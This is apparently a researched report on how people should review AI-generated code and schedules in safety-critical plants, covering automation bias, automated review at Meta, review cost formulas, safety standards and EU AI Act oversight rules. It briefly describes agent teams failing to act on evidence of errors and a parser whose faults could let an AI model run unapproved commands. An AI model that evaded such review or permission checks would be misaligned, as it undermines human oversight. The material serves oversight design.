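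Models from different companies can therefore help, but a larger test found little benefit from mixing them. Yang and colleagues had an agent combine three reviews of the same change. On average, a single GPT-5.6-Sol review found about 57% of the bugs, compared with 61% for three combined reviews from the same model and 60% for three from different models. Combining reviews cost more than three times as much as a single review. Asking GPT-5.6-Sol for a more comprehensive list raised its score to 63% at no extra cost, but the same request barely helped Claude Opus 5.

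Two models are most likely to both miss a fact about a particular plant, such as the link between pumps A and B. Using a model from another company doesn't make it more likely that the reviewer will know that fact. The same comment or faulty specification can also mislead both models. A second AI reviewer is therefore most useful when it works from the site's written safety rules, after someone who knows the plant has reviewed them.

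Agents that work as a team can also pass errors on to one another. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines 95 failed runs of such teams, most of which were working on research questions. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so it cannot show how often agents catch each other's mistakes. The exact percentages are also uncertain because Claude did the classification. Still, the results are a reason to use a reviewer that starts from the rules and the evidence rather than from the team's account of its work.

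### Dispatchers, planners and machine-made plans

No published study appears to examine how planners, dispatchers or controllers review schedules made by generated code. The nearest evidence comes from older planning tools. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, tested three versions of a flight-planning tool with 27 airline dispatchers and 30 pilots. When the computer suggested a plan early on, the suggestion affected how people understood the situation and judged the alternatives. A poor suggestion could strongly influence them towards a poor decision.

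Something similar happened to the developers who started from ChatGPT's review. In both cases, people saw the machine's answer before forming their own view. A dispatcher could instead note the day's main risks, or sketch a rough plan, before opening the generated schedule.

Checking a program's recommendations is hardest when it matters most. *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* (Zieger and Richta, 2025) describes a trial on the German railways of a program that recommends how to resolve conflicts between trains. It is meant to help particularly in stressful situations with many conflicts, when dispatchers have little time to think the problem through on their own.

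*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US military academy at West Point with the general public and found that both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed wrong advice. The experiment did not test whether people notice problems that the AI has not mentioned, which a reviewer usually has to do to catch a silent error in a schedule.

Familiarity with the work also seems to matter. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that much of the evidence for automation bias came from online workers with no stake in the task. The evidence was much weaker or absent when specialists did tasks from their own jobs. Dispatchers may therefore be less prone to automation bias when they review a finished schedule than when they review the code, since reading code is not part of their job.

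### Measures against overreliance

One measure is to make reviewers answer a question about the AI's work before they can accept it. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this with 214 people who reviewed AI-written plans, and drafts based on them, for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error. One group had to identify the assumptions behind a step in the plan, and another had to choose the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

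The group that identified assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans, and the group that considered a failed step accepted the most. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the group that just clicked "Proceed". Participants rated doing both exercises as more helpful than doing either alone, but the combination gave no significant benefit either, so reviewers' ratings of a measure are a poor guide to whether it works.

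The paper's statistics also conflict. In the raw figures, the assumptions group gave the most accurate feedback, but in a model that adjusts for differences between people, its feedback was significantly less accurate than the "Proceed" group's. The same reversal appears in the results for faulty and error-free tasks, so accuracy may have been coded backwards in the model. Until somebody resolves this, the experiment only weakly supports adding such a question to an approval form.

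Ghosh and colleagues also describe earlier work on simpler decisions, in which Buçinca and colleagues reduced overreliance by making people consider why an AI suggestion might be wrong. This worked better than showing them the AI's explanation, which can increase overreliance by making the system look competent. However, people often found the most effective measures the most frustrating.

Feedback on past reviews looks more promising. After the first round of their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants which of their solutions had failed. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but their checks were better targeted and they more often understood the results. All participants received the feedback, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

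A recent visible failure may also make people more careful, but apparently not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after an obvious one. When a task with correct code came between the two, they fixed only 1 of 11. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence. If the effect is real, a single warning at the start of a shift would do little to improve later reviews, and occasional test cases with known faults might work better.

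The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. If approving a schedule takes one click but rejecting it means filling in a form and building a new schedule by hand, a tired operator has a strong reason to approve it.

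## Deciding which code a person must review

People miss many silent errors even in short programs, and few sites have many people who can both read code and understand the plant. An organisation therefore has to decide which code most needs their review. Some safety engineers want a qualified person to review all safety-related code. Some large software companies have people review risky changes and approve low-risk ones automatically. Others want automatic verification to replace code reading altogether.

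### Reviewing all safety-related code

The best reason to have a person review all the code is that a reviewer who knows the plant may notice that the code is missing a rule nobody wrote down. A policy without exceptions also protects reviewers from colleagues who are short of time and insist that their change is small.

Ladkin (2025) goes further in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, writing that code from a language model cannot satisfy the main safety standards for industrial plants, aircraft and cars, which the next section describes. The industrial standard alone has more than 50 documentation requirements for software, and he expects that nobody would believe a model's output stating that they had all been met. This objection is strong against using a model alone but weaker when a company's engineers produce the documents and test evidence themselves,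 although that work takes up much of the time saved by using the model.

In *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in systems that control physical equipment. That advice fits a model that makes decisions while the plant is running. If a model writes a scheduling program beforehand, the program is fixed and people can test it before use. The agencies also mention maintenance scheduling as a task where language models can help.

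A policy of reviewing everything does not guarantee that people will do it. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites measurements of 22,000 developers by the company Faros AI. As their teams went from little use of AI to heavy use, the median review took more than five times as long, and changes accepted without review rose by 31.3%. Osmani points out that this happened because reviewers could not keep up, not because anyone had decided to stop reviewing.

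Reviewers can also catch more problems when they are sent only selected cases instead of everything. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which this raised the detection rate by about 15%, with the false alarm rate held at 1%.

### Letting low-risk changes through

Meta uses a system called RADAR to decide which code changes need a human reviewer. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, explain that the amount of code in a typical change had doubled in a year and that each developer was submitting 51% more changes. Developers there keep reusable instructions for an AI agent, for jobs such as removing unused code. A change made from these instructions goes live without human review only if it passes every stage:

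1. The instructions have a good record: no incidents in the past 60 days, few reversals or rejections, and enough accepted changes to judge by.
2. The change touches no excluded code, such as code that falls under financial reporting law.
3. A model trained to predict incidents ranks the change among the safest 20%, or the safest 50% for instructions with a strong record.
4. An AI reviewer finds no sign of risk and rates its own confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher.
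5. No person rejects the change during a waiting period after approval.

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and put 331,720 of them live. Developers reversed the changes it reviewed at a third of the rate for other changes, and these changes caused incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. The comparison does not show that automatic review is as good as a person's, because RADAR handles changes selected for low risk. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the riskiest 10% of changes include 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% then include the remaining 40%, so the incident rate among the risky changes is higher by a factor of

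(60 / 10) / (40 / 90) = 13.5,

before anybody has reviewed anything.

A plant would struggle to copy Meta's risk score because it has few accidents to learn from, whereas Meta has a huge number of past changes. LDRA, which sells software testing tools, quotes a US military safety standard that calls the failure probability of a single software function "difficult at best" to determine and rules out estimating it from historical data. Engineers following the standard instead consider how severe the harm could be and how much control the software has. *Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems* (Tran, Tran and Tran, 2022) adds that software with more control over hazardous functions needs more work to show that it is reliable. A plant can use severity and control to set the level of review without any accident statistics.

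Reviewers also need to know where to look within a program. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) notes that language models present all parts of a change with the same confidence, which doesn't help reviewers focus on the riskiest parts. A second Meta system, described by Maddila, Rashik and colleagues (2026) in *From Code Review to Code Critique*, tries to provide that help. One model inferred the purpose of the change from the developer's conversation, without seeing the code, and another described what the code did, without seeing the conversation. A third step compared the two accounts and scored the difference from 0 to 100. On 118 changes, the scores agreed closely with those of human graders (0.907, where 1 is perfect agreement).

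This comparison could reveal that a program is missing a pump rule stated in the request, but not a rule that nobody mentioned. The same system also ranks the parts of a change that most need a person's attention. Maddila and colleagues tested the ranking only on problems that a reviewer could find from the change itself, so the results provide little evidence about faults that only someone who knows the plant would recognise.

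### Verification in place of reading

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, makes the best case for not reading generated code. A small, trusted program can check a mathematical proof about the code, so it doesn't matter if the language model that wrote the proof is unreliable. The obstacle used to be the labor of writing proofs. The proof for one 8,700-line operating system kernel took 20 person-years and ran to 200,000 lines. Kleppmann expects language models to make such proofs easy to produce, after which people would look at generated code as rarely as they now look at the machine code that a compiler produces. O'Reilly's *Beyond Code Review* makes the same comparison and adds that reading generated code soon takes up all the time saved by generating it.

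The comparison with a compiler is imperfect because a compiler translates from a language in which every statement has an exact meaning, and "always keep the plant cooled" does not have one. It leaves open, for example, whether one pump is enough in August. Somebody has to decide that before anyone can prove the code correct, and *The Specification Spectrum* objects that such a proof first requires a flawless and complete specification. Kleppmann accepts that the difficulty moves to the specification, but argues that writing one is far easier than writing a proof by hand.

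Latent Space's *How to Kill the Code Review* proposes the rule "Code must not be reviewed by humans" and relies instead on layers of imperfect checks. Because language models are unreliable judges of their own work, the article recommends having them write a verification script. For a scheduler, that script would be an independent checker. If a model writes the checker and nobody reads it, the plant depends on unreviewed generated code, but the checker is short enough for a person to read in full.

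### A parser whose developer rarely reads its code

Stannard, in *Software 2.0*, describes a real project that runs this way. His parser breaks computer commands into their parts, and an AI assistant called Netclaw uses the result to decide whether it needs a person's permission to run a command. A wrong result can let the assistant run something that its user never approved. Netclaw has thousands of active installations, yet Stannard rarely reads the parser's code. He gives three reasons why this works:

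- **Narrow task:** The parser identifies the parts of a command and does not judge whether it is safe. If a command is too complex to analyse, the parser reports that and stops.
- **Cheap verification:** Stannard has collected thousands of commands with their expected results, and the parser can run through them in under a minute.
- **Fast feedback:** He also runs the assistant that uses the parser, so a day or two of work reveals new failures, which he adds to the tests.

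An industrial scheduler can have a narrow task if its owners restrict it to one plant and have it refuse any request not on a fixed list. Even then, the parser needs only the information in the command, while a maintenance schedule also depends on facts about the plant, such as whether the third pump is really out of use.

Verifying a scheduler can take less work and be more thorough than verifying the parser. Stannard needs an expected result for each command, while a program that contains every scheduling rule can check any schedule, including one nobody foresaw. A scheduler without such a checker does not meet this condition.

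Schedulers usually don't meet the condition of fast feedback. A plant may make only one schedule a day, and a missing pump rule may have no effect until a second crew arrives, so the first visible failure could be an accident. Simulations and old schedules can provide some feedback earlier, but only on the situations they include.

Stannard calls his project a rare exception and advises people to read most code that language models write. He also gives no failure rate for the parser, so his account shows that a developer can work this way but not how safe it is.

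### Seven factors

A program's owners should rate the severity of harm by the worst plausible outcome, not the usual one. The faulty pump program is harmless with one crew but stops the cooling with two, so its owners should treat it as capable of stopping the cooling. A program that schedules office painting needs less attention, unless it takes crews away from safety work.

A fault is reversible only if the harm it causes can be undone. Engineers at Meta can quickly restore the previous version of a program, which limits the damage from many faults, but restoring the previous version of a maintenance program does not repair equipment that has already overheated. The best time for a review is therefore before the first step that nobody can undo.

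The time left to intervene helps only if someone will notice the problem. If a plant overheats 30 minutes after both pumps stop, and the temperature alarm sounds after 25 minutes, the operator has five minutes to find the cause and restart a pump that a crew has taken apart. A timetable published on Monday for work on Thursday gives people three days to object, but they may have no reason to object if the error produces no warning.

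If an independent checker is complete and can block unsafe schedules, reviewers can spend their time on its rules rather than on the scheduling code, which changes much more often.

Novelty matters because a good record on one kind of request is weak evidence about another. At Meta, RADAR evaluates each set of instructions by its own record, even though two sets can produce identical changes. If a grid operator has safely skipped review for requests with exact figures, that is no reason to skip it for a request that only describes a heatwave, because language models handle that kind of request much less well.

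A request can sound precise and still be an incomplete specification. In Uddin's study, safety managers cited the regulation and the calculation they wanted but left out the site's measurements, which the models often invented. A site can require generated code to stop and report any missing value instead. If the safety rules are missing, people should complete the specification before they spend time on the code.

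Code kept after an emergency deserves a review before it is used again, because reuse increases both the harm it could cause and the value of reviewing it.

### When a review pays for itself

For harm that people are willing to measure in money, a simple calculation combines several of these factors. Let *p* be the chance that the code still contains a harmful fault after the automatic checks, *d* the chance that the reviewer finds and corrects it, *L* the loss if nobody does, and *c* the cost of the review, including any delay. The expected cost is *pL* without a review and *c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L* with one. The review is therefore worth its cost when

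*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

The figures below are illustrative. They assume a 2% chance of a fault, a reviewer who finds 60% of faults and a review that costs 1,200.

| | Large possible loss | Small possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the fault remains (*L*) | 500,000 | 20,000 |
| Expected loss avoided (*p* × *d* × *L*) | 6,000 | 240 |
| Cost of the review (*c*) | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Net result | gain of 4,800 | loss of 960 |
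| Review pays if *p* is above | 0.4% | 10% |

With these values of *p*, *d* and *c*, the review is worth doing if the possible loss is above 100,000. Reuse can justify a review even for the smaller loss. If the fault does 20,000 of damage every time the code runs and nobody notices the cause, each run adds 240 to the expected loss that a review would avoid. After five runs the total is 1,200, which equals *c*, so the review is worth doing if the site will use the code six times or more.

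### What the calculation leaves out

Nobody knows *p* precisely, and a clean record proves less than it seems to. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, gives the standard formula. If *n* independent cases contain no errors, the highest error rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is

*U* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

After 50 faultless programs, *U* is 5.8%, nearly three times the 2% assumed above. A site would need 149 faultless programs to support a figure of 2%, and 2,995 to support 0.1%. These have to be separate programs, because a year of good schedules from one program is evidence about that program but not about the next one the language model writes.

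As the last row of the table shows, the manager can use the calculation without knowing *p*. If the possible loss is 500,000, the manager only has to ask whether the chance of a harmful fault could be above 0.4%, and for most generated code it could. Even the smaller loss might justify a review, because about 12% of the outputs that returned the right value in the expert study described earlier were still wrong, although not all of those errors would do harm.

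Reviewers can also damage correct code. Lonkar derives much the same rule but counts every error that remains after the review, including any that the reviewer adds. If *e* is the chance that a reviewer spoils a correct program, and the new fault would cost as much as the old one, the condition becomes

(*p* × *d* − (1 − *p*) × *e*) × *L* > *c*.

If *e* is only 1%, the benefit in the large-loss example falls from 6,000 to 1,100, which is less than the cost of the review. Sites should therefore repeat all the automatic checks after a reviewer edits the code.

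Heavy workloads lower *d*. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) cite a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day instead of the typical 50. They trained a system that takes into account how many cases a person has already handled before sending another. It was more accurate than methods that assume people never tire. However, the tests used image classification and simulated people, whose accuracy rose briefly and then fell, in one version from 95% towards 50%.

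An unnecessary review can therefore increase the expected loss on other programs. Suppose an extra review of a low-risk program avoids an expected loss of 240 but tires the reviewer, so that *d* falls from 0.60 to 0.59 for five later programs with a possible loss of 500,000 each. The expected loss on those programs rises by 5 × 0.02 × 0.01 × 500,000 = 500. This is more than the 240 avoided, so the extra review would do more harm than good even if it cost nothing.

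The calculation is also the wrong way to decide whether to review code that could cause severe injury. Engineers do not normally accept an avoidable risk of death because a review costs slightly more than the expected loss, and no choice of *L* makes that acceptable. Lonkar recommends fixed limits, so that good results elsewhere cannot offset a missed limit. Suppose one program always obeys nine of its ten rules but always breaks the pump rule, while another obeys each rule 85% of the time. The first has the better average, 90%, but stops the cooling every time. Both fail under fixed limits. If no version of a system meets the limits, people must keep reviewing its output, and nobody may loosen the limits after seeing the results.

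Human review alone is not enough to meet such a limit. With the illustrative figures, 0.8% of programs would still contain a harmful fault after review. Where people could be badly hurt, a site needs both a human review of the safety rules and an independent means of enforcing them. The calculation can then help managers decide how to use any remaining reviewing time.

### Research on when to send a case to a person

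*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) shows that a site whose reviewers cannot handle every case worth reviewing should rank the cases by the expected benefit of review and start at the top. Each additional case then brings less benefit than the one before, so doubling the number of reviewers less than doubles the total benefit. The paper also proves that handing decisions to a person raises accuracy only if the person is right more often than the system on those cases. If 98% of programs are sound, a reviewer whose verdict is right 95% of the time would lower overall accuracy. The review may still be worthwhile, because missing a dangerous fault usually does far more harm than rejecting a sound program.

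Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, studied which parts of a case a person should judge. In their simplest model, the value of asking a person about part *j* is

*β*j² × *V*j,

where *β*j measures how strongly the person's judgement of that part affects the outcome, and *V*j how much that judgement varies in ways the AI's assessment does not predict. They tested the method on up to 3,408 scientific papers, with reviews divided into ten aspects such as novelty and clarity. Human judgements on three well-chosen aspects predicted the papers' average scores almost as well as judgements on all ten.

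For the pump program, this is a reason to have a person check how the two pumps depend on each other before checking how the program prints its results. The dependence matters greatly, and a language model cannot know it. But a site should not use the method to drop a safety rule from the list. The method is designed to reduce the average error, so it can neglect a part that is nearly always right but occasionally fatal. Also, a language model had extracted the human judgements from existing reviews.

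A site might ask an AI reviewer to estimate *p*. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026) tested four AI code reviewers with one kind of error weighted ten times as heavily as the other. When their instructions included this weighting, all four did worse by that measure than if they had rejected everything. All four improved when the researchers asked for the probability with both errors weighted equally, then had ordinary code apply the ten-to-one weighting. A site should therefore ask the AI only how likely a fault is, and do the multiplication separately.

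### Typical cases

The recommendations below follow from the seven factors, and the law may require more. "Schedule" means a person looks at the finished plan. Where a case includes a complete checker, the checker also tests every plan and can block it.

| Case | What a person reviews | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Timetable for office painting that uses no safety crews | Schedule | Mistakes are cheap and easy to reverse |
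| Daily maintenance schedule from approved code, with new data of the usual kind and a complete checker | Schedule | The earlier code review still applies, and a planner may notice a rule that nobody wrote down |
| One-off shutdown schedule with a complete checker and several days before work starts | Specification and schedule | The checker does not depend on the scheduling code, and nobody will reuse that code |
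| The same shutdown schedule without a complete checker | All three | Reading the code may reveal a rule that the schedule happens to obey this time |
| New safety rule in a maintenance program that will run for months | All three, and the checker's version of the rule | One fault could affect every later schedule |
| Grid request that only describes a heatwave | All three | Somebody must choose the lines and limits, and models often get such changes wrong |
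| Port emergency that needs a new schedule within seconds | Specification and permitted changes beforehand; code before any reuse | Nobody can review the schedule in time, so a checker must be able to block it |
| Movement sequence for a robot near people | All three, with a simulation | The sequence is both code and plan, and the forbidden zones may appear only in the specification |
| Control logic that acts directly on pumps or valves | Specification and code, with proofs where possible | There is no finished schedule to inspect and little time to intervene |
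| Independent checker written by a language model | Specification and code | Other reviews rely on it, and it is short enough to read in full |
| Any safety-related request with missing rules or measurements | Specification first, then as in the matching row above | Neither the code nor the schedule can show what the site forgot to state |

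## What safety standards and the law require

Safety standards require more checking when a failure could cause more harm, regardless of who or what wrote the code. The law adds duties for some AI systems. Planning and scheduling software does not fit neatly into either, because it often counts as advisory even when a bad schedule could lead to someone's death.

### How severity sets the amount of checking

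IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic and software-based safety systems in industry. Suppose a plant would overheat dangerously once every five years without an automatic shutdown system, and the company decides that it can tolerate this once in 10,000 years. The shutdown system may then fail, each time the plant needs it, with a probability of at most

(1/10,000) ÷ (1/5) = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000.

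The standard sorts such targets into four *safety integrity levels* (SILs). For a system needed at most once a year, SIL 1 means that it fails between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 of the times it is needed, and each higher level is ten times stricter. The shutdown system here must meet SIL 3.

Engineers cannot reliably estimate a failure rate for software, so the level determines how they have to work. The standard lists techniques and how strongly it recommends each one at each level. Formal proof, for example, has no recommendation at SIL 1, is "recommended" at SIL 2 and 3, and is "highly recommended" at SIL 4. Higher levels also require more independent assessors, from a separate person at SIL 1 to a separate organisation at SIL 4.

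DO-178C does the same job for software on board aircraft. Its levels depend on the worst effect a failure could have.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | Objectives needing independence | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Every statement, every decision, and each condition within a decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Every statement and decision |
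| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No set coverage |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | No set coverage |

*Functional Safety and Industry Standards*, from the testing-tool vendor Vector, describes the Level A coverage rule as among the most demanding in any standard. Testers must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. For the decision "pump A is running or pump B is running", three tests are enough: only A running, only B running, and neither running.

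Coverage measures only the code that exists. The faulty pump program from earlier has no pump rule, so tests can run every line and still miss the fault. Coverage is especially weak for solver models because most of their rules are plain statements that execute on every run, so a single run may cover nearly all of them.

### Tracing every rule to the code

Both standards deal with missing rules through *traceability*, a record that links each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. The links have to work in both directions. QA Systems' *IEC 61508 and Safety-Critical Software* explains that this lets engineers confirm that the code addresses every requirement and find code that isn't based on any requirement.

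In the pump plant, the requirement "at least one pump must always run" would have its own row in the record, with one space for the lines of code that implement it and another for a test that fails without them. The first space would be empty for the faulty program. Tracing the code back to the requirements would have exposed the 70-kilogram worker that a language model invented in Uddin's guardrail script, because no requirement included one.

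Leaving out a stated rule was the most common cause of error in the hard problems that Wang, Song and colleagues examined. Traceability is meant to catch such omissions, but it can't catch the omission of a rule that never became a requirement. A language model can also fill in the traceability record, so someone has to confirm that the lines of code listed for each requirement do what it demands.

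Independence under DO-178C means that someone other than the developer verifies the work, although a tool may do an equivalent check. If an engineer asks a language model for the code, the sensible reading is that the engineer is the developer and a colleague must verify it. This is an interpretation, because Ladkin knows of nothing in these standards that provides for ordinary code written by a language model.

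### Why a language model is hard to qualify

*Tool qualification* is the evidence a safety standard requires before engineers may trust a software tool's output without a full check. IEC 61508 divides development tools into three classes. As the safety certification company UL (2024) explains, a class T1 tool, such as a text editor, produces nothing that can contribute to the running code. A class T2 tool helps with testing or verification, so an error in it can hide a defect. A class T3 tool, such as a compiler, produces output that contributes to the running code.

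A language model that writes safety-related code is therefore a T3 tool, and one that only reviews such code is T2. The standard calls for evidence that a T3 tool conforms to its specification, either from successful use on similar work or from validation tests. Without that evidence, engineers have to control the effects of the tool's faults.

For aircraft, DO-330 sets five tool qualification levels. A tool whose output becomes part of Level A software needs TQL-1, the strictest, which requires roughly as much evidence as Level A software itself. A tool that can miss an error but cannot introduce one usually needs TQL-5, the least strict.

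Some code generators do qualify. MathWorks' *Qualification of Embedded Coder and AUTOSAR Blockset* describes one that turns an executable model into C or C++ code. Because the model has an exact meaning, testers can work out what the code should do and check whether it does. But MathWorks' *IEC Certification Kit Supported Standards and Products* warns that using qualified tools does not ensure that the resulting software is safe.

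Ordinary language isn't exact, so nobody can write a complete test of whether a language model translated a request correctly. The model may also answer the same request differently each time, as Fares and Herbold found with simple edits to robot programs. DO-330's stricter levels also require developers to trace the tool's code back to requirements, but a language model's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers that nobody can trace this way. If the supplier replaces the model, evidence gathered on the old one no longer applies.

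The usual alternative to qualifying a tool is to verify its output fully. DO-178C requires qualification only if a project uses a tool to skip, reduce or automate a required process without verifying what the tool produced. Engineers can therefore use an unqualified language model if they put its code through every review, trace and test that the level demands. *axivion for ai powered workflows* describes how Qt applies this principle with its code analyser. The analyser applies the same rules to AI-written and manual code, and it contains no AI, so that customers can still qualify it. However, an analyser of this kind finds violations of coding rules and can't check a plant's requirement to keep one pump running.

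When fully verifying the scheduling code would take too long, a site may put its effort into the independent checker instead. If the plant relies on the checker to block dangerous schedules, the checker performs a safety function, and IEC 61508 may apply to it in full. Applying the standard to the checker is still far less work than applying it to every version of the scheduling code.

### Advisory software that can remove a protection

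IEC 61508 applies to the systems a plant relies on to reduce a risk, such as a shutdown system. A program that proposes dates for servicing pumps is usually not such a system, so it receives no safety integrity level. DO-178C similarly covers the software on an aircraft and not the program that schedules the aircraft's maintenance.

But the protection depends on the schedule. Suppose each cooling pump is broken 1% of the time and the two break down independently. The chance that the plant has no cooling at a given moment is then:

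| Pumps in service | Chance of no cooling |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 |
| One, while a crew works on the other | 0.01 |
| Neither, while crews work on both | 1 |

Routine servicing raises the risk a hundredfold for a few hours, which the plant's engineers can plan for. The faulty schedule removes the protection altogether, and the program that produced it may have had no safety classification.

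NASA's test, described earlier, would cover this program because the criterion is whether software contributes to a hazard, and a site can adopt that test voluntarily. IEC 61508 can also help. It requires an operation and maintenance plan that sets out the restrictions needed to keep the plant safe, and the pump rule belongs in that plan. Whoever writes the specification for the scheduling code, or the rules for its checker, should start from that plan.

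### Whether generated scheduling code is an "AI system"

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, regulates AI systems according to their intended use. Its definition of an AI system depends mainly on whether the system "infers" from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A language model plainly does this, but it is much less clear whether a scheduling program it wrote does.

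The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) list "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that can make software an AI system, but exclude classical heuristics (rules of thumb for finding a good solution quickly), programs that only follow fixed rules written by people, and systems that speed up well-established optimisation methods. *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, from the Irish civil liberties group ICCL, points out that the guidelines are inconsistent because they exclude systems for improving mathematical optimisation but give minimising a cost function as an example of an AI system's objective.

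A hand-written scheduler that passes its constraints to a conventional solver probably falls outside the Act's definition of an AI system. An identical program written by a language model could have a different legal status if the Act and the guidelines are read literally. The Act's introduction excludes systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons", and people would not have defined this program's rules alone. Under the guidelines, the definition also covers the phase in which a system is built.

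The better reading is that only the language model is an AI system. Once finished, the generated program runs the same fixed instructions as an equivalent hand-written program and infers no more than that program does. But the guidelines do not discuss this case, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer.

The legal position changes if the language model stays part of the running system, as in the port system of Zhao and colleagues, which rewrites scheduling functions during an emergency. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat linked AI components as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision. A company therefore could not avoid the rules by splitting the language model and the scheduler into separate products.

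### When the Act counts a system as high-risk

Few duties apply to all AI systems. The demanding ones, including human oversight, apply to "high-risk" systems. One high-risk category covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Under the draft guidelines, this category applies only to organisations that a member state has formally identified as critical. It would not normally cover a chemical plant's cooling pumps.

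The draft also excludes systems that only support, inform, organise or optimise. It includes systems that detect the need to schedule maintenance, if skipping the work could directly endanger the infrastructure and people. So a program that detects a worn pump may be high-risk, while a program that then takes both pumps out of service at once seems to be excluded as optimisation.

The law is worded more broadly than the draft. As amended by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Act defines a safety component as one that either fulfils a safety function or endangers people or property if it fails or malfunctions. According to the amendment's introduction, optimising performance is not a safety function. A scheduler that only optimises performance therefore does not meet the first half of the definition, but if it can stop a power station's cooling, it seems to fit the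 second half well. The European Commission wrote its draft two months before the amendment and concentrated on direct protection, so a grid company that relies on the exclusion for optimisation is taking a legal risk.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples, shows that the official reading of the high-risk category is narrow. The Commission excludes a system that forecasts imbalances in the electricity grid because it has no direct link to harm, even though the Commission accepts that a malfunction could mislead the people who plan generation and affect the grid's stability. The examples are also hard to reconcile with one another. A system that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about load and shutdowns, but not if it detects them for an operator to check.

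Adding a human reviewer does not in itself take a system out of the category. The draft guidelines explicitly state that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose, and that oversight is a duty that follows from the classification. However, a separate backup that would prevent the harm counts in deciding whether something is a safety component.

The table applies these texts to an electricity company that its government has identified as critical. The answers are interpretations, and the final guidelines and court rulings could differ from them.

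| Arrangement | AI system? | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer uses a general language model to write a maintenance scheduler | The language model is | No, unless the company gives the model itself a safety purpose |
| The finished scheduler, which calls a conventional solver | Probably not | Only if it is an AI system after all |
| Language model that changes the grid model at every request, linked to a solver that sets generator outputs | Yes, taken together | Disputable: it optimises, but a failure could endanger people |
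| Learned system that detects worn parts and calls for maintenance | Yes | Yes, if skipping the work could directly cause harm and it is not just one precaution among several |

A company that repurposes a general-purpose AI system for a high-risk use takes on the provider's legal duties under Article 25 of the EU AI Act.

### The human-oversight article and its dates

The European Commission's *Article 14*, as amended, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret the output, override or ignore it, and stop the system safely. The article singles out systems that give people information or recommendations, as most schedulers do.

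Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require anyone to read code before it runs. Its two-person rule applies only to remote biometric identification, so a second person does not have to confirm a schedule. Article 26 requires the organisation using a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's clause on overreliance puts the duty mainly on providers, is hard to enforce, and does too little about the design and working conditions that cause automation bias. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants missed most of the silent defects despite a warning, which also gives reason to doubt that awareness is enough.

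These rules are not yet in force. The European Union postponed them in July 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready:

| Systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, including critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The rules apply to a system already in service on the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amendment does not make clear whether regenerating part of a scheduler counts as a significant change, which will matter to companies that do so every week.

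Article 14 does not apply directly to aircraft, railways or machinery. Each sector's own legislation is meant to impose the requirements instead. The 2026 amendment added machinery to this group, and the Commission must write matching requirements into the machinery rules so that they apply by 2 August 2028.

Any company whose engineers use a language model at work must already take measures to support their understanding of AI. The amended law does not require the company to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of understanding.

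### Guidance for engineers

NASA's *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance*, part of its software engineering handbook, recommends keeping AI out of safety-critical uses unless the appropriate authority approves a documented safety case, which is a reasoned argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough. The handbook states that "no provable means yet exists" to certify AI for safety-critical roles. A project that uses AI in such a role must be able to explain why it needs AI there and whether anything else checks the AI's actions.

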